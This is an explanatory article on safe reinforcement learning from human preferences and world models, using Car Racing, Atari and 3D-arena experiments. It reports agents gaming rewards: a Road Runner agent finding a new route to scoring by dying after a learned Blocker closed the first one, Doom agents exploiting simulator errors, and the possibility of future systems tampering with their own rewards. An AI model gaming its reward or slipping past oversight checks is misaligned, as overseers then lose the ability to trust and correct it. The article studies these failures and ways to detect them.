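# Learning safe agent behaviour from human preferences and justifications without a reward function or known dynamics

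## Why agents must sometimes learn without a reward function or a simulator

Safe learning from human preferences is a branch of machine learning in which agents must learn a task without doing harm in the process. An agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as the controller of a car or a robot arm. Engineers usually train agents with a reward function, which is a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and a simulator, in which the agent can fail without causing real damage. Many practical tasks have neither. Good driving is hard to reduce to a formula, and for many machines and places nobody has a program that accurately predicts the result of each action. The methods in this field instead learn a model of the reward from people's judgements and a model of the environment from recordings of past behaviour.

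### Car Racing and the terms of reinforcement learning

Researchers test much of this work on Car Racing, a simple computer game in which the player looks down on a car and a winding road with grass on either side. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, the input is a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and the output is three numbers, for steering (from −1, full left, to +1, full right), gas and braking. The image is the *state*, the situation in which the agent has to act, and the three numbers are the *action*. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The *dynamics* are the way the environment changes in response, for instance how far the car slides when it brakes in a bend. One run of the game is an *episode*, and its sequence of states and actions is a *trajectory*.

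The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. In the documented version of the game, each frame subtracts 0.1 points and each track tile the car visits adds 1000/N, where N is the number of tiles, so a driver who finishes in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Neither term depends on whether the car is on the grass, so a driver who leaves the road loses only time. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) instead gives +10 for each new tile and −1 for veering onto the grass or the kerb. Even in a simple game, someone has to decide whether and how much to penalise driving on the grass.

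Researchers model this setting as a *Markov decision process*, a tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) is the reward, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement learning* methods look for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. The agent acts, receives rewards, and adjusts its policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. A *model-free* algorithm does this without building a predictor of the dynamics.

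### Safe exploration

Errors in a game do no harm, but a car learning by trial and error on a real street has to hit a post before it can learn to avoid posts. Researchers call this the problem of *safe exploration*. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues explained in *Trial without Error* (2017) that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the result.

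Kazantzidis and colleagues measured how often an agent drives on the grass while learning directly in the Car Racing game. They trained DrQ-v2, a strong model-free algorithm for image input, with the true reward, which they withheld from the other methods in their comparison. DrQ-v2 reached a mean return of about 2,800, the best in the study, but only after roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, equivalent to fifty full episodes of 1,000 steps. The trained policy still sometimes left the road because it maximised the return, and a tile is worth ten times the penalty for driving on the grass, so a fast driver can gain more by clipping a corner than it loses.

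Increasing the penalty for unsafe behaviour does not always make training safer. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, trained a model-free agent to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without walls. Even in the best case, the agent fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to, although it lost a point for each fall. Training failed to converge when the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10 points.

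### Why the usual remedies do not apply

The largest body of work on safe reinforcement learning is *constrained* reinforcement learning, which adds a second function, the *cost*, and requires the policy to keep the accumulated cost below a limit while maximizing reward. An engineer must usually write both functions in advance, although some methods learn the cost from people. Rahtz and colleagues point out that other approaches to safe exploration require a list of all unsafe states, a reasonably smooth state space, a safe policy to start from, or a separate system that can determine whether an action is safe.

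In tasks such as driving, writing the reward function is the harder part. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) argues that a designer cannot foresee everything an agent might do in a complex domain, so a formula that suits common situations may go wrong in rare ones. The paper uses the trolley problem as an example, in which a train conductor can divert a train from several people towards one. A consequentialist and a deontologist would give the same instructions whenever one track is empty. Their reward functions differ only in the rare case where there are people on both tracks and more on the current one, so ordinary experience of trains would not reveal which function the designer had in mind.

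An agent's errors would be harmless in a simulator, but programmers can build an accurate simulator only if they know the dynamics. Saunders and colleagues add that the tasks where safety matters most involve people, and that a simulator of these tasks would have to predict how people change their strategy in response to the machine.

Imitation learning needs neither a reward nor a simulator, since the agent copies recorded demonstrations. It also needs less data than learning a model of the whole environment. But the quality of the demonstrations limits the agent's performance, and a small deviation from the demonstrator's behaviour can lead the agent to unsafe actions. Improving the copied policy with reinforcement learning may also reintroduce catastrophic behaviour. Offline reinforcement learning also avoids a simulator, because it computes a policy from recordings alone. It needs a reward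 for the recorded steps, which people could supply through a reward model. Rahtz and colleagues object that people could then judge only the recorded behaviour, and that without a simulator nobody could estimate the policy's safety before running it on the real machine.

### Human intervention during training

One early remedy was to put a person between the agent and the environment, as Saunders and colleagues did with three Atari games. At every step, the overseer saw the state and the agent's proposed action. If the action was catastrophic, the overseer sent a safe one to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty in place of the reward. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, on the overseer's decisions, and it replaced the overseer for the rest of training.

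The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders the player must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner the player must not lose a life on the first level. A player can avert each of these at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. In Pong and Space Invaders the agents learned to play well without causing a single catastrophe. The Pong Blocker also prevented catastrophes when used with other agents, including one that had earlier earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

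Road Runner went less well, with deaths falling from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but not to zero. In that game, the agent can score more by dying at the right time, because it then repeats the first level, which yields more points than the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for its pursuer. The Blocker probably failed because this position looked unlike anything in its training images. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting labels and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

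The researchers also tested whether a penalty alone, without the block, would prevent catastrophes. The penalty made them rare but never stopped them entirely. In Pong, the researchers traced this to the network forgetting what it had learned about the forbidden zone as it continued to learn. Even after it had mastered the game, the probability it assigned to a forbidden move kept swinging between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3. An agent that keeps learning in this way therefore needs something to block forbidden moves for as long as it learns.

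The main obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to a little under four and a half hours. But ρ was as low as 166 only because a fresh agent blunders all the time. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, ρ rose to about 100,000, and with so careful an agent from the start the overseer would need 110 days to gather the same 120 examples. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might take 100 million frames to find every room with a ledge to fall from, the estimate is at least a year. The fewer accidents an agent is prone to, the longer the person has to watch.

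Frye and Feige (2019), in *PARENTING*, reduce how much a human must watch the agent by having it call for help only in unfamiliar surroundings. If it has already asked f times in the same local situation, it asks again with probability pᶠ. The supervisor, or "parent", picks one of two candidate actions or rejects both, and the answers train the policy directly. In a small grid with water to fall into, an agent using ordinary reinforcement learning died about 2,300 times before it found the best policy. Under *PARENTING*, the agent died 15 times with p = 0.5 and 0.6 times on average with p = 0.99, though the higher setting required 49 questions.

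These numbers are striking, but they come from a tiny world in which the parent was a program that gave perfect answers. The agent's "local situation" was just the four cells next to it, so the same combinations soon recurred. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so a real system would need some other measure of familiarity. Frye and Feige suggest a neural network that estimates novelty. The agent must also stop until the answer arrives. Kazantzidis and colleagues reject continuous oversight because it burdens the person too much and is impractical wherever a machine has to keep running.

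Saunders and colleagues suggested ways to reduce the overseers' work, two of which resemble the later methods. An agent with a good model of its world might learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them, much as chemists avoid harmful substances to which nobody has yet been exposed. Overseers might also explain why an action was catastrophic, instead of only labelling it, so that the network could learn from fewer examples.

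### The setting and its assumptions

Reddy and colleagues first described the setting that the later methods share. The agent does not know the dynamics, the reward function or which states are unsafe, and its designers cannot freely generate experience. A person can judge whether a particular case is good or unsafe, so the reward exists in those judgements but not as a formula. Kazantzidis and colleagues add that states are images and that both states and actions are continuous, which rules out methods that list every situation in a table. Three further assumptions matter most.

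The available recordings contain states, actions and the states that followed, but no rewards, and they must be numerous and varied enough to train a simulator. Somebody has to produce them in the real environment, which qualifies any claim that training is safe. Kazantzidis and colleagues count no unsafe states in training because their agent never acts outside the learned simulator, yet their recordings include some deliberately unsafe driving to represent past failures. In the experiments of Rahtz and colleagues, the people who made the recordings committed all the safety violations before deployment.

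Rahtz and colleagues think it reasonable to assume, for present tasks, that a person can recognise an unsafe state, or at least a wider region around it. They doubt that this will hold for future systems, which might tamper with their own rewards in ways that people cannot detect. They also note that some dangers give no visible warning. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the instant it opens its grip, so recordings of careful behaviour may contain no near miss to learn from.

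Answering questions takes a person time and effort, so the methods are designed to need few questions and to make each one informative. The person answers questions about clips from the learned simulator offline, and never has to react in time to save a real machine.

To test more than one kind of danger, Kazantzidis and colleagues built a harder version of the game, *Obstacle Car Racing*. It adds potholes, which slow the car abruptly, and other cars, which are scripted to steer towards the nearest piece of track, keep to a fairly low speed and slow down for sharp bends. The researchers kept a minimum distance between obstacles of the same kind, partly to limit the data that the world model needs and partly to make the crash figures easier to interpret. The agent should cover as many new tiles as it can while avoiding the grass, the potholes and the other cars. Three rates measure its safety: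 the *grass rate* (the share of an episode's steps that the car spends on the grass or kerb), the share of passed potholes that it hits, and the share of passed cars that it hits. In both versions, the original game stands in for the real world, and people playing at a keyboard supplied the recordings.

ReQueST (Reddy and colleagues) and DROPJ (Kazantzidis and colleagues) follow the same four steps. First, both learn a *world model*, a simulator that predicts the results of actions, from the recordings. Second, they use the world model to produce *imagined trajectories*, in which a crash harms nobody. ReQueST computes these by optimisation, while in DROPJ a person drives inside the simulator. Third, people judge the imagined behaviour, and their answers are used to train a *reward model*, a network that scores states and actions. ReQueST asks for a label on each step (good, unsafe or neutral),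 whereas DROPJ asks which of two short clips is better and whether safety is the reason. Fourth, the agent acts in the real environment using *model predictive control*, which means it simulates many action sequences in the world model, scores them with the reward model, executes the start of the best one, and plans again.

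## Learning a world model from recorded behaviour

The world model replaces a simulator that could not be written by hand. It must predict the next camera image from the current image and an action, and continue for long enough that a person can judge the result. DROPJ uses the design from *World Models* by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), who tried it on the same Car Racing game. A variational autoencoder compresses each image, a recurrent network keeps a memory of what has happened so far, and a mixture density network predicts the next compressed image. All three are trained on the reward-free recordings.

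### Compressing the image

DROPJ crops each game image to 84 by 84 pixels, which removes the score and some grass at the sides. Each colour image still contains 21,168 numbers, most of them redundant because patches of grass look much alike. An *encoder* network reduces the image s to 32 numbers, the *latent state* z, and a *decoder* network turns z back into an image ŝ.

The autoencoder is "variational" because the encoder does not output z directly. It outputs a mean mᵢ and a standard deviation vᵢ for each of the 32 numbers, and the program draws zᵢ at random from the corresponding bell curve. The standard training loss is

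L = ‖s − ŝ‖² + ½ Σᵢ (mᵢ² + vᵢ² − 1 − ln vᵢ²).

The squared difference penalises a poor copy of the image, and the sum penalises codes that lie far from zero or are too exact. A number with m = 0 and v = 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one with m = 3 and v = 0.1 adds about 6.3. This penalty packs the codes closely together, so a code between two familiar ones still decodes to a plausible picture. The simulator needs this because most of the codes it decodes are predicted rather than encoded from real images.

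The compression loses some detail. When Ha and Schmidhuber applied the method to the shooting game Doom, the reconstructed images did not always show the right number of monsters. A loss that adds up errors over all pixels gives little weight to a small object, even if the agent must not hit it. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore used larger images (128 by 128 pixels) and 64 latent numbers for Obstacle Car Racing.

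### Predicting the next state

A single image does not show how fast the car is moving or whether it has begun to spin. The dynamics model therefore carries a memory h, a list of 256 numbers that the recurrent network updates at every step:

h′ = f(h, z, a).

The network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a common type that learns which information to keep and which to discard. To measure how much the memory helps, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a very simple driving policy with the game's own reward. When its only input was the compressed image, the policy wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 on average. With h as an additional input, it scored 906, just above the 900 points that count as solving the game.

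The mixture density network turns h′ into a probability distribution over the next latent state, in the form of a weighted sum of five bell curves:

p(z′ | h′) = Σₖ qₖ N(z′; mₖ, vₖ²).

Here qₖ is the probability of the k-th curve, and mₖ and vₖ are its centre and width. The usual training loss is −ln p(z′), where z′ is the latent state that came next in the recording. The loss is small when the network assigned that state a high probability.

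The mixture is useful when more than one outcome is possible. Suppose another car is equally likely to move one metre left or one metre right. A network that outputs a single value and minimises squared error will predict the average, which is that the car goes straight on, even though it never does. A mixture can place half of its probability on each side, and the simulator then draws one of the two.

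To run the simulator, the program encodes one starting image, takes an action, updates the memory and draws z′ from the distribution. It then uses z′ as the next z and repeats the cycle without further input from the real environment. The decoder turns z′ into a picture when a person needs to see it.

### The cost in data and computing time

Kazantzidis and colleagues train the autoencoder first and then train the dynamics model on the encoded recordings. The autoencoder takes about 80% of the computing time. The table compares their three world models with those that Rahtz and colleagues trained for the three-dimensional arena with apples.

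| | Car Racing | With potholes | With potholes and cars | 3D arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size in pixels | 84 × 84 | 128 × 128 | 128 × 128 | 96 × 72 |
| Size of memory (LSTM units) | 256 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Recorded episodes | 600 | 600 | 800 | 15,000 |
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | up to 900 |
| GPU-hours per model | 10 | 33 | 42 | about 2,700 |

For Car Racing, Kazantzidis and colleagues recorded 600 episodes, far fewer than the 10,000 episodes of random actions that Ha and Schmidhuber used for the same game. They drove the episodes themselves because random driving would not resemble the records that exist for a real task. If an episode takes about thirty seconds to drive, as it did in their learned simulator, 600 episodes amount to five hours of driving. According to ilkaza's code page for *DROPJ*, the recordings take up about 25 gigabytes for Car Racing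 and 79 for the version with potholes and cars. The page also links to the trained world models, so other researchers don't have to train their own.

The arena required far more labour. Twenty contractors worked eight hours each (160 person-hours) and produced about 10 million frames. Training one model took about two weeks on eight GPUs, and the researchers trained six models, one for each version of the arena.

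### Training on longer predictions

A dynamics model that learns to predict one step ahead always starts from a real state in training. In use, it starts from its own previous prediction, which is slightly wrong. Rahtz and colleagues reduced this mismatch with a loss that covers many future steps. For each recording, their program picks six starting points and encodes the images up to each one. From there it predicts 150 steps ahead using only the recorded actions, decodes ten of the predictions into images, and sums the squared pixel differences from the real frames. If a small error at step 20 distorts the image at step 120, the loss rises, and training can correct the early error.

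Their model remained coherent over long sequences and reproduced a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. But it outputs a single prediction, whereas DROPJ's model outputs a distribution. It therefore cannot represent two possible futures, and squared error pushes its prediction towards a blurred average of them.

### Whether the recordings must contain accidents

The model's predictions are reliable only in situations that resemble the recordings. A model trained only on careful driving may therefore be wrong about the situations the agent has to avoid. Where accidents are harmless, researchers can solve this by collecting more data. Ha and Schmidhuber propose a loop in which the agent explores, the new recordings improve the model, and the agent earns a bonus for reaching places where the predictions are poor. In a dangerous environment, the same bonus would drive a real machine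 towards the situations the model predicts worst.

The recordings must therefore include dangerous situations from the start. Kazantzidis and colleagues ask for recordings of past failures, which an operator may already have, or of failures staged at low cost. For example, a vehicle can stop gently against a foam barrier, or a robot can drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Rahtz and colleagues also suggest plastic cups, hoping that the model will generalise to the dangerous case.

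Training the world model on a harmless substitute, such as a plastic cup in place of a porcelain one, can work because the model only has to predict that the cup falls when the gripper opens. A person who watches the predicted clip can then mark the fall as unsafe, even if the clip shows the cup bouncing. The substitution fails when the harmless object behaves differently before the accident, for instance if the plastic cup is so light that the robot can swing it in ways that would make a porcelain cup slip.

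Some accidents, such as driving a car off a cliff, are too dangerous to stage for a recording. Kazantzidis and colleagues therefore define the unsafe states as those close to the cliff, which a driver can visit under controlled conditions. This works if there is a margin between safety and disaster, but there is none for a porcelain cup held over a stone floor. Rahtz and colleagues see only a partial solution for that case. An agent that has learned to carry the cup with the gripper closed may stay so close to that behaviour that it never needs to learn about dropping. This would not have been enough in one of their own tests, where the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks that stood on the way to the apples.

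The environment may also behave differently in the states that matter than in the recorded ones. Helicopter aerobatics involve forces that do not occur in level flight, so recordings of ordinary flying would not teach a model to predict them. Someone would have to record aerobatic flights, and few pilots can fly them, so the work could not be divided among many contractors.

Rahtz and colleagues tested whether agents need recordings of accidents to learn safe behaviour. Their contractors had made some mistakes, so the original recordings included falls off the edge and collisions with the blocks. The researchers removed every episode with a fall or collision and trained new dynamics models on the rest. They then collected new human feedback on clips from these models and trained new reward models, so that nothing learned from the accidents carried over from the earlier run. The resulting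 agents were about as safe as before, both at the edge and among the blocks.

This is good evidence that a model can support safe behaviour without a recorded accident, but it does not show that recordings of cautious behaviour are enough. The contractors had instructions to explore the arena thoroughly, including its edges, and the filter removed only episodes in which somebody fell or touched a block, so the remaining recordings could still show the edge from close by. The people giving feedback also had to assign the lowest score as soon as the agent came too close, so the agent could learn to turn back before it reached the part of the arena where the model had no data. The experiment therefore supports the advice about cliffs but does not settle the case of the porcelain cup.

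Getting good coverage also takes work. Rahtz and colleagues found that some contractors stood idle or walked in a straight line for much of an episode, and they counted the actions in each recording to make sure such episodes were rare. The keyboard allowed only full movement or none, so their software varied the strength of each movement at random to cover the values in between. They used the true rewards to check that enough episodes showed an apple being eaten. A real task would not provide those rewards, so they suggest training classifiers to recognise the important situations instead.

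### How much data is enough

More data produces better predictions, but with diminishing returns. Rahtz and colleagues trained twenty dynamics models on different fractions of 100,000 episodes. One failed to train properly. Across the other nineteen, error fell smoothly as the dataset grew, roughly following a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced the error by about the same proportion. The visible improvement levelled off near 100,000 episodes, and even the largest dataset left some blurring, which the researchers attribute to the design of the network. They generated the episodes with random actions, so the curve shows the effect of quantity but provides little evidence of how well human explorers cover dangerous situations.

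In *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, the conference version of the DROPJ work, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues compared nine datasets of 10 to 600 episodes. They stopped at 600 because the error on held-out recordings was barely falling and the predicted sequences looked good.

They then tested how much a worse world model would harm the driving. They trained models on only 25 and 10 episodes, and repeated the later steps with the same amount of simulated driving and the same number of human answers. The model trained on 25 episodes could barely reproduce a bend, but the car still drove fairly well in the real game. With safety justifications, the return and the grass rate were only slightly worse than with 600 episodes. Both worsened more when the reward model had learned from preferences without reasons. With 10 episodes, the planner could no longer use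 the model, and the car managed only trivial driving.

Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the result to the simplicity of what people taught the agent, which was to stay on the road and avoid the grass. The controller probably helped too, because it plans only a short way ahead and starts again from a real image every few steps, so the model never has to predict a whole bend correctly. Neither explanation extends to harder tasks, and in Obstacle Car Racing the agent normally needed more recordings. The comparison also covers only ten test episodes for each model, and the game's main danger, green grass beside a grey road, is visible in almost every frame. A rare hazard might not appear in 25 recorded episodes, and the average return would hardly show the gap.

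The researchers also changed the game after training, and describe the effects without giving figures. The agent coped with driving the track in the opposite direction, a wider road, and a new colour for either the grass or the road. It also coped, slightly less well, with a larger car that handled differently. It drove much worse when the grass and road both changed colour. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reward model, which had probably learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger. For such small changes, they recommend adding a few new recordings and human answers, or varying the colours, textures and lighting of the original recordings in advance.

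### Hallucinations and compounding errors

A learned simulator can *hallucinate*, showing things that are not there. In the arena, an apple could vanish as the agent approached and reappear when it backed away. If the red blocks were not visible in the first frame, the model placed them in arbitrary positions, so Rahtz and colleagues started the agent only in corners from which it could see them. This remedy is not available on a street, where a hazard may be out of view when the simulation starts.

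Errors also compound, because each prediction is the starting point for the next. A slightly misplaced kerb becomes part of the scene from which the model predicts the following frame. After enough steps, the simulated state may be unlike anything in the recordings, and predictions from such states are even worse. In the arena, some long sequences ended with the whole scene turning into a jumble of colours. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that resetting the memory h to zero every 50 steps helped slightly, possibly because this discards accumulated errors.

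Hallucinations affect the human feedback as well as the driving. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to ignore any apple they weren't sure was there, and suspect that unstable pictures caused many of the reward model's mistakes. DROPJ lets people skip unclear clips. People had to skip more clips in the obstacle version, which is one reason that version needed more questions.

An agent that optimises its behaviour inside the model can also exploit the model's errors. Ha and Schmidhuber found this in Doom, where they trained an agent entirely inside a world model to dodge fireballs and scored it by the number of steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early runs, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs fade as they formed, neither of which is possible in the real game.

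The researchers could make this harder with a *temperature* setting, which controls how randomly the simulator samples the next state. At a low temperature, the simulator almost always produces the most likely next state. Monsters then never fire, because firing is a less likely branch of the mixture. The table gives the average number of steps agents survived after training at each temperature.

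| Temperature | In the world model | In the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that acted at random survived 210 steps in the real game, longer than the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator. A more random simulator is harder to exploit, but too much randomness leaves the agent with little to learn. The researchers found the best setting only by running the agents in the real game, which a dangerous task does not allow. DROPJ uses a temperature of 1.0, at which the Doom simulator still overstated survival by about a third. However, DROPJ's agent has less opportunity to exploit such errors because its controller compares only fifteen action sequences at a time.

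### Larger world models

Rahtz and colleagues had also hoped to use the learned simulator to test the finished agent before it entered the real environment. The simulator would have had to remain coherent for a whole episode and match the real environment closely. It did neither, and they concluded that such testing would have to wait for better video models.

World models have since improved, but mostly under conditions that the safe setting does not allow. Kazantzidis and colleagues cite the Dreamer series, one version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, and related systems that predict more stably over long periods and handle more complex environments. These systems collect data by letting the agent act in the real environment, where it may do harm, and they often rely on a hand-written reward. Other researchers have trained policies from images entirely offline, but their recordings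 included rewards.

V-JEPA 2, a large world model from 2025, shows that a more general model may need a lot of data. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then refined it with recordings of robots. This approach could suit dangerous tasks, since the model learns how things generally move from video and needs data from the machine itself only for the refinement. The refinement data would still have to include the hazards peculiar to that machine.

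Kazantzidis and colleagues note that a world model plans efficiently because it predicts an abstract code and leaves out much of the detail that a video generator would reproduce. A planner can use the code alone, but methods that learn from human judgement also need pictures, because a person cannot judge a code. DROPJ's decoder therefore has to turn the code back into a picture clear enough to show whether a wheel is on the kerb.

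## Generating imagined behaviour for people to judge

A world model can produce any number of imagined trajectories, but a person has time to judge only short clips from them, called *segments*. The choice of segments limits what the reward model can learn. If no segment shows the car on the grass, the reward model's score for a grassy image is only extrapolated from other images, and the planner will still use that score to choose actions.

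Random behaviour is a poor source of segments. When Rahtz and colleagues fed random action sequences into their model of the arena, only about 10 of 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple, which was the task. Reddy and colleagues also found that agents acting in the Car Racing game rarely produced the unsafe examples that a reward model needs.

### How ReQueST computes its segments

The best segment to show would be the one whose labels most improve the agent's later performance. Nobody can compute this directly for a realistic task, because it requires an average over all possible trajectories of the best policy for each updated reward model. ReQueST uses four simpler measures of usefulness instead. For each measure J, it looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

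J(τ) + λ log p(τ).

Here p(τ) is the probability of the trajectory under the world model. It is proportional to the probability of the starting state multiplied by the probability of each later state given the state and action before it. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets how much weight realism, as measured by p(τ), gets relative to usefulness. Because the models are neural networks, the program can calculate how a small change to any latent state or action would alter the total, and it uses this to improve the trajectory in many small steps.

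The table lists the four versions of J, with the segments that Reddy and colleagues obtained from each in Car Racing.

| What J rewards | What the segments showed | What the labels can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within the reward model | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down | Uncertainty about borderline cases |
| High predicted reward | The car follows the road and takes a bend | Bad behaviour that the reward model scores highly |
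| Low predicted reward | The car leaves the road as fast as possible | A shortage of unsafe examples |
| Novelty | The car stands still | Gaps in the labelled data |

The reward model consists of four networks, each of which estimates the probability that a step is good, unsafe or neutral. Their disagreement, J, is the average divergence between each network's estimate and the mean of all four. J is zero when the estimates are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two networks are certain that a step is good and two are certain that it is unsafe. Novelty is the distance between the latent states in a new segment and those in the segments already labelled. It is most useful early on, when the networks' disagreement does not yet reliably show what they have not learned.

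The program finds the behaviour for which the current reward model predicts the highest reward and shows it to a person, who can mark it as bad before any real machine carries it out. This tests for *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the reward model through behaviour that people would not approve of.

The procedure starts with a few labelled demonstrations, which need not be good. In each round, the program computes one segment for each J, the person labels every step, and the program retrains the four networks on all the labels so far. The segments also show the person what the reward model has learned. The person can stop once the high-reward segments look good, the low-reward segments look bad, and the segments the networks disagree on are also hard for a human to judge.

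With λ = 0, the states in a segment do not have to follow from one another, so the program can show a place that the agent could not reach in the time available. The picture may also make no sense. At the other extreme, λ = ∞, the program chooses the actions and the world model computes the states that follow. The segment is then always possible according to the model, but it may never reach the most informative situations.

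### ReQueST's results with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, programs that labelled each step using the true reward. In one task, an agent moved around a square with a goal and a trap. During training it started in the lower left corner, near the goal, but in the test it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. The researchers wrote the dynamics for this task by hand, and each segment was a single step to any point in the square.

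They compared ReQueST with two methods that collected segments by acting in the training environment, either at random or by following the current reward model. Both rarely came near the trap. Their reward models recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents got caught in the trap 75% of the time and never completed the task. ReQueST's reward model recognised all the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap.

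The researchers also measured how often each reward model classified a neutral or unsafe state as good. The demonstrations had moved up and to the right to reach the goal, so the first reward model predicted even higher rewards further in that direction. ReQueST's high-reward segments therefore went to the upper right corner, where the simulated user labelled them neutral, and the error rate became low. The other methods never collected labels there, so their reward models continued to misclassify those states.

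The paper describes this task as a sanity check, designed to favour segments from outside the training experience. When the agents were tested from the training starting point, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. The same happened in a handwritten-digit task when the test conditions matched those in training. ReQueST did better in that task when training used the digits 5 to 9 and the test used 0 to 4, but this advantage depended on an image generator that had been given all ten digits. In these two tasks, the benefit came from covering situations that the agent would meet later but not in training.

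Car Racing is a better test because the world model was learned and the tracks came from the same distribution in training and testing. ReQueST still beat both methods, mainly because those methods collected few unsafe examples. It also beat random driving inside the world model, so part of the gain came from the choice of segments. Leaving out the low-reward segments hurt performance most. In the square, only leaving out the disagreement segments hurt performance.

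The best λ also differed between tasks. An intermediate value was best for the digits, zero worked in the square, and Car Racing needed λ = ∞. When states were chosen freely in Car Racing, the segments were incomprehensible even at high λ, and searching for novelty at λ = 0 led to the blank white area beyond the edge of the map. The researchers therefore started each segment from a recorded image and used the world model to generate the rest. Because programs labelled the segments, the experiments do not show how well people would have understood them.

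### Two rounds of feedback from people

Rahtz and colleagues used human feedback and a simpler schedule. One contractor spent about eight hours judging 500 clips of random behaviour, each 50 frames long. The researchers trained a reward model on these judgements and used it to generate 200 more clips, 100 with high predicted reward and 100 with low. They did not use the disagreement or novelty objectives, and the program adjusted only the actions, as with λ = ∞. A contractor judged the new clips in about two hours, and the researchers then trained the final reward model.

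The contractors drew a curve for each clip rating the situation at every moment, based mainly on the distance to the nearest visible apple, so a clip could be useful even if the agent never ate anything. When the researchers used ReQueST's three labels instead, "good" applied only at the moment of eating, so the first reward model had about ten examples of success. The resulting agent barely managed to eat one apple per episode. Rahtz and colleagues suspect that these labels also made optimisation harder, because small changes in the actions hardly affect a reward that appears only when an apple vanishes.

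The agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 judged clips, which suggests that the reward model needs far less human work than the world model. But the researchers drew those clips from both rounds, so the result does not show how much the optimised clips contributed.

### Human driving inside the world model

DROPJ replaces the optimisation with a person who drives inside the world model using the arrow keys. Kazantzidis and colleagues drove ten episodes of about 30 seconds each for Car Racing, and 60 episodes for the version with obstacles. The driver explores widely and leaves the road on purpose. The program cuts segments at random from these drives, because more complex ways of selecting segments gave no significant advantage in early trials.

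The researchers call this the *one-shot* technique because the person produces all the imagined trajectories before any feedback or reward training begins. To isolate its effect, they built a variant called DROS, which uses human driving but keeps ReQueST's three labels. A real person provided the labels for both DROS and ReQueST. DROS had the higher average return at every number of labels tested, but neither had a consistently lower grass rate.

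The statistical evidence for the higher return is weak. The researchers compared the best model of each method over ten test episodes, and a one-sided test gave p = 0.0605. Chance alone would produce an advantage at least this large for DROS about 6% of the time. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value. For the grass rate, p was 1.0. Human driving may therefore have improved performance, but there is no sign that it made the agent safer.

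Kazantzidis and colleagues attribute the better return to more varied segments. Their measure of diversity takes several successive states, scales each to length 1, and calculates the determinant of the matrix of their inner products. For two states with inner product c, the determinant is 1 − c², so nearly identical states with c = 0.9 give 0.19 and less similar ones with c = 0.5 give 0.75. The sum of these determinants along a segment averaged 25.64 for DROS and 14.38 for ReQueST.

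This measures how much the scene changes within a segment, not how much segments differ from each other. A clip of a stationary car would score close to zero even if it were the only such clip in the collection. A two-dimensional map of all the states gives better evidence of variety across the collection. The DROS segments spread widely on this map, while the ReQueST segments formed tighter clusters.

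The saving in time is much clearer. ReQueST took 3 minutes and 13.58 seconds to compute one segment of 50 steps. Its best model used 75 segments, so the person spent about 242 minutes waiting and about 102 minutes labelling. The best DROS model needed five minutes of driving and about 61 minutes of labelling. With the same number of labels as that DROS model, ReQueST still needed 145 minutes of computing.

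These times depend on the hardware, and much of the waiting comes from the schedule, because ReQueST retrains the reward model after every few segments and the person has to be available each time. With two large batches, as in the arena experiment, the computer can work while nobody is waiting. Batching does not remove the computation, which may grow with longer segments and with machines that have more controls.

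### What human driving can miss

A person shows the dangers that come to mind. ReQueST covered a few regions on the map of states that the human driver did not. Kazantzidis and colleagues think these were probably rare situations that the agent did not need to prioritise. That is reasonable for a racing game, but a rare situation can matter most for safety, as in the trolley example that motivated ReQueST.

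Human driving also provides no test for reward hacking, because the driver finishes before a reward model exists. If the reward model later gives a high score to a strange manoeuvre that nobody drove, none of the driven segments will reveal the error. To fill the gaps in coverage, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest training a reward model on human driving first and then running one or a few rounds of optimisation. High-reward segments from those rounds would also test for reward hacking. The researchers did not report an experiment with this combination.

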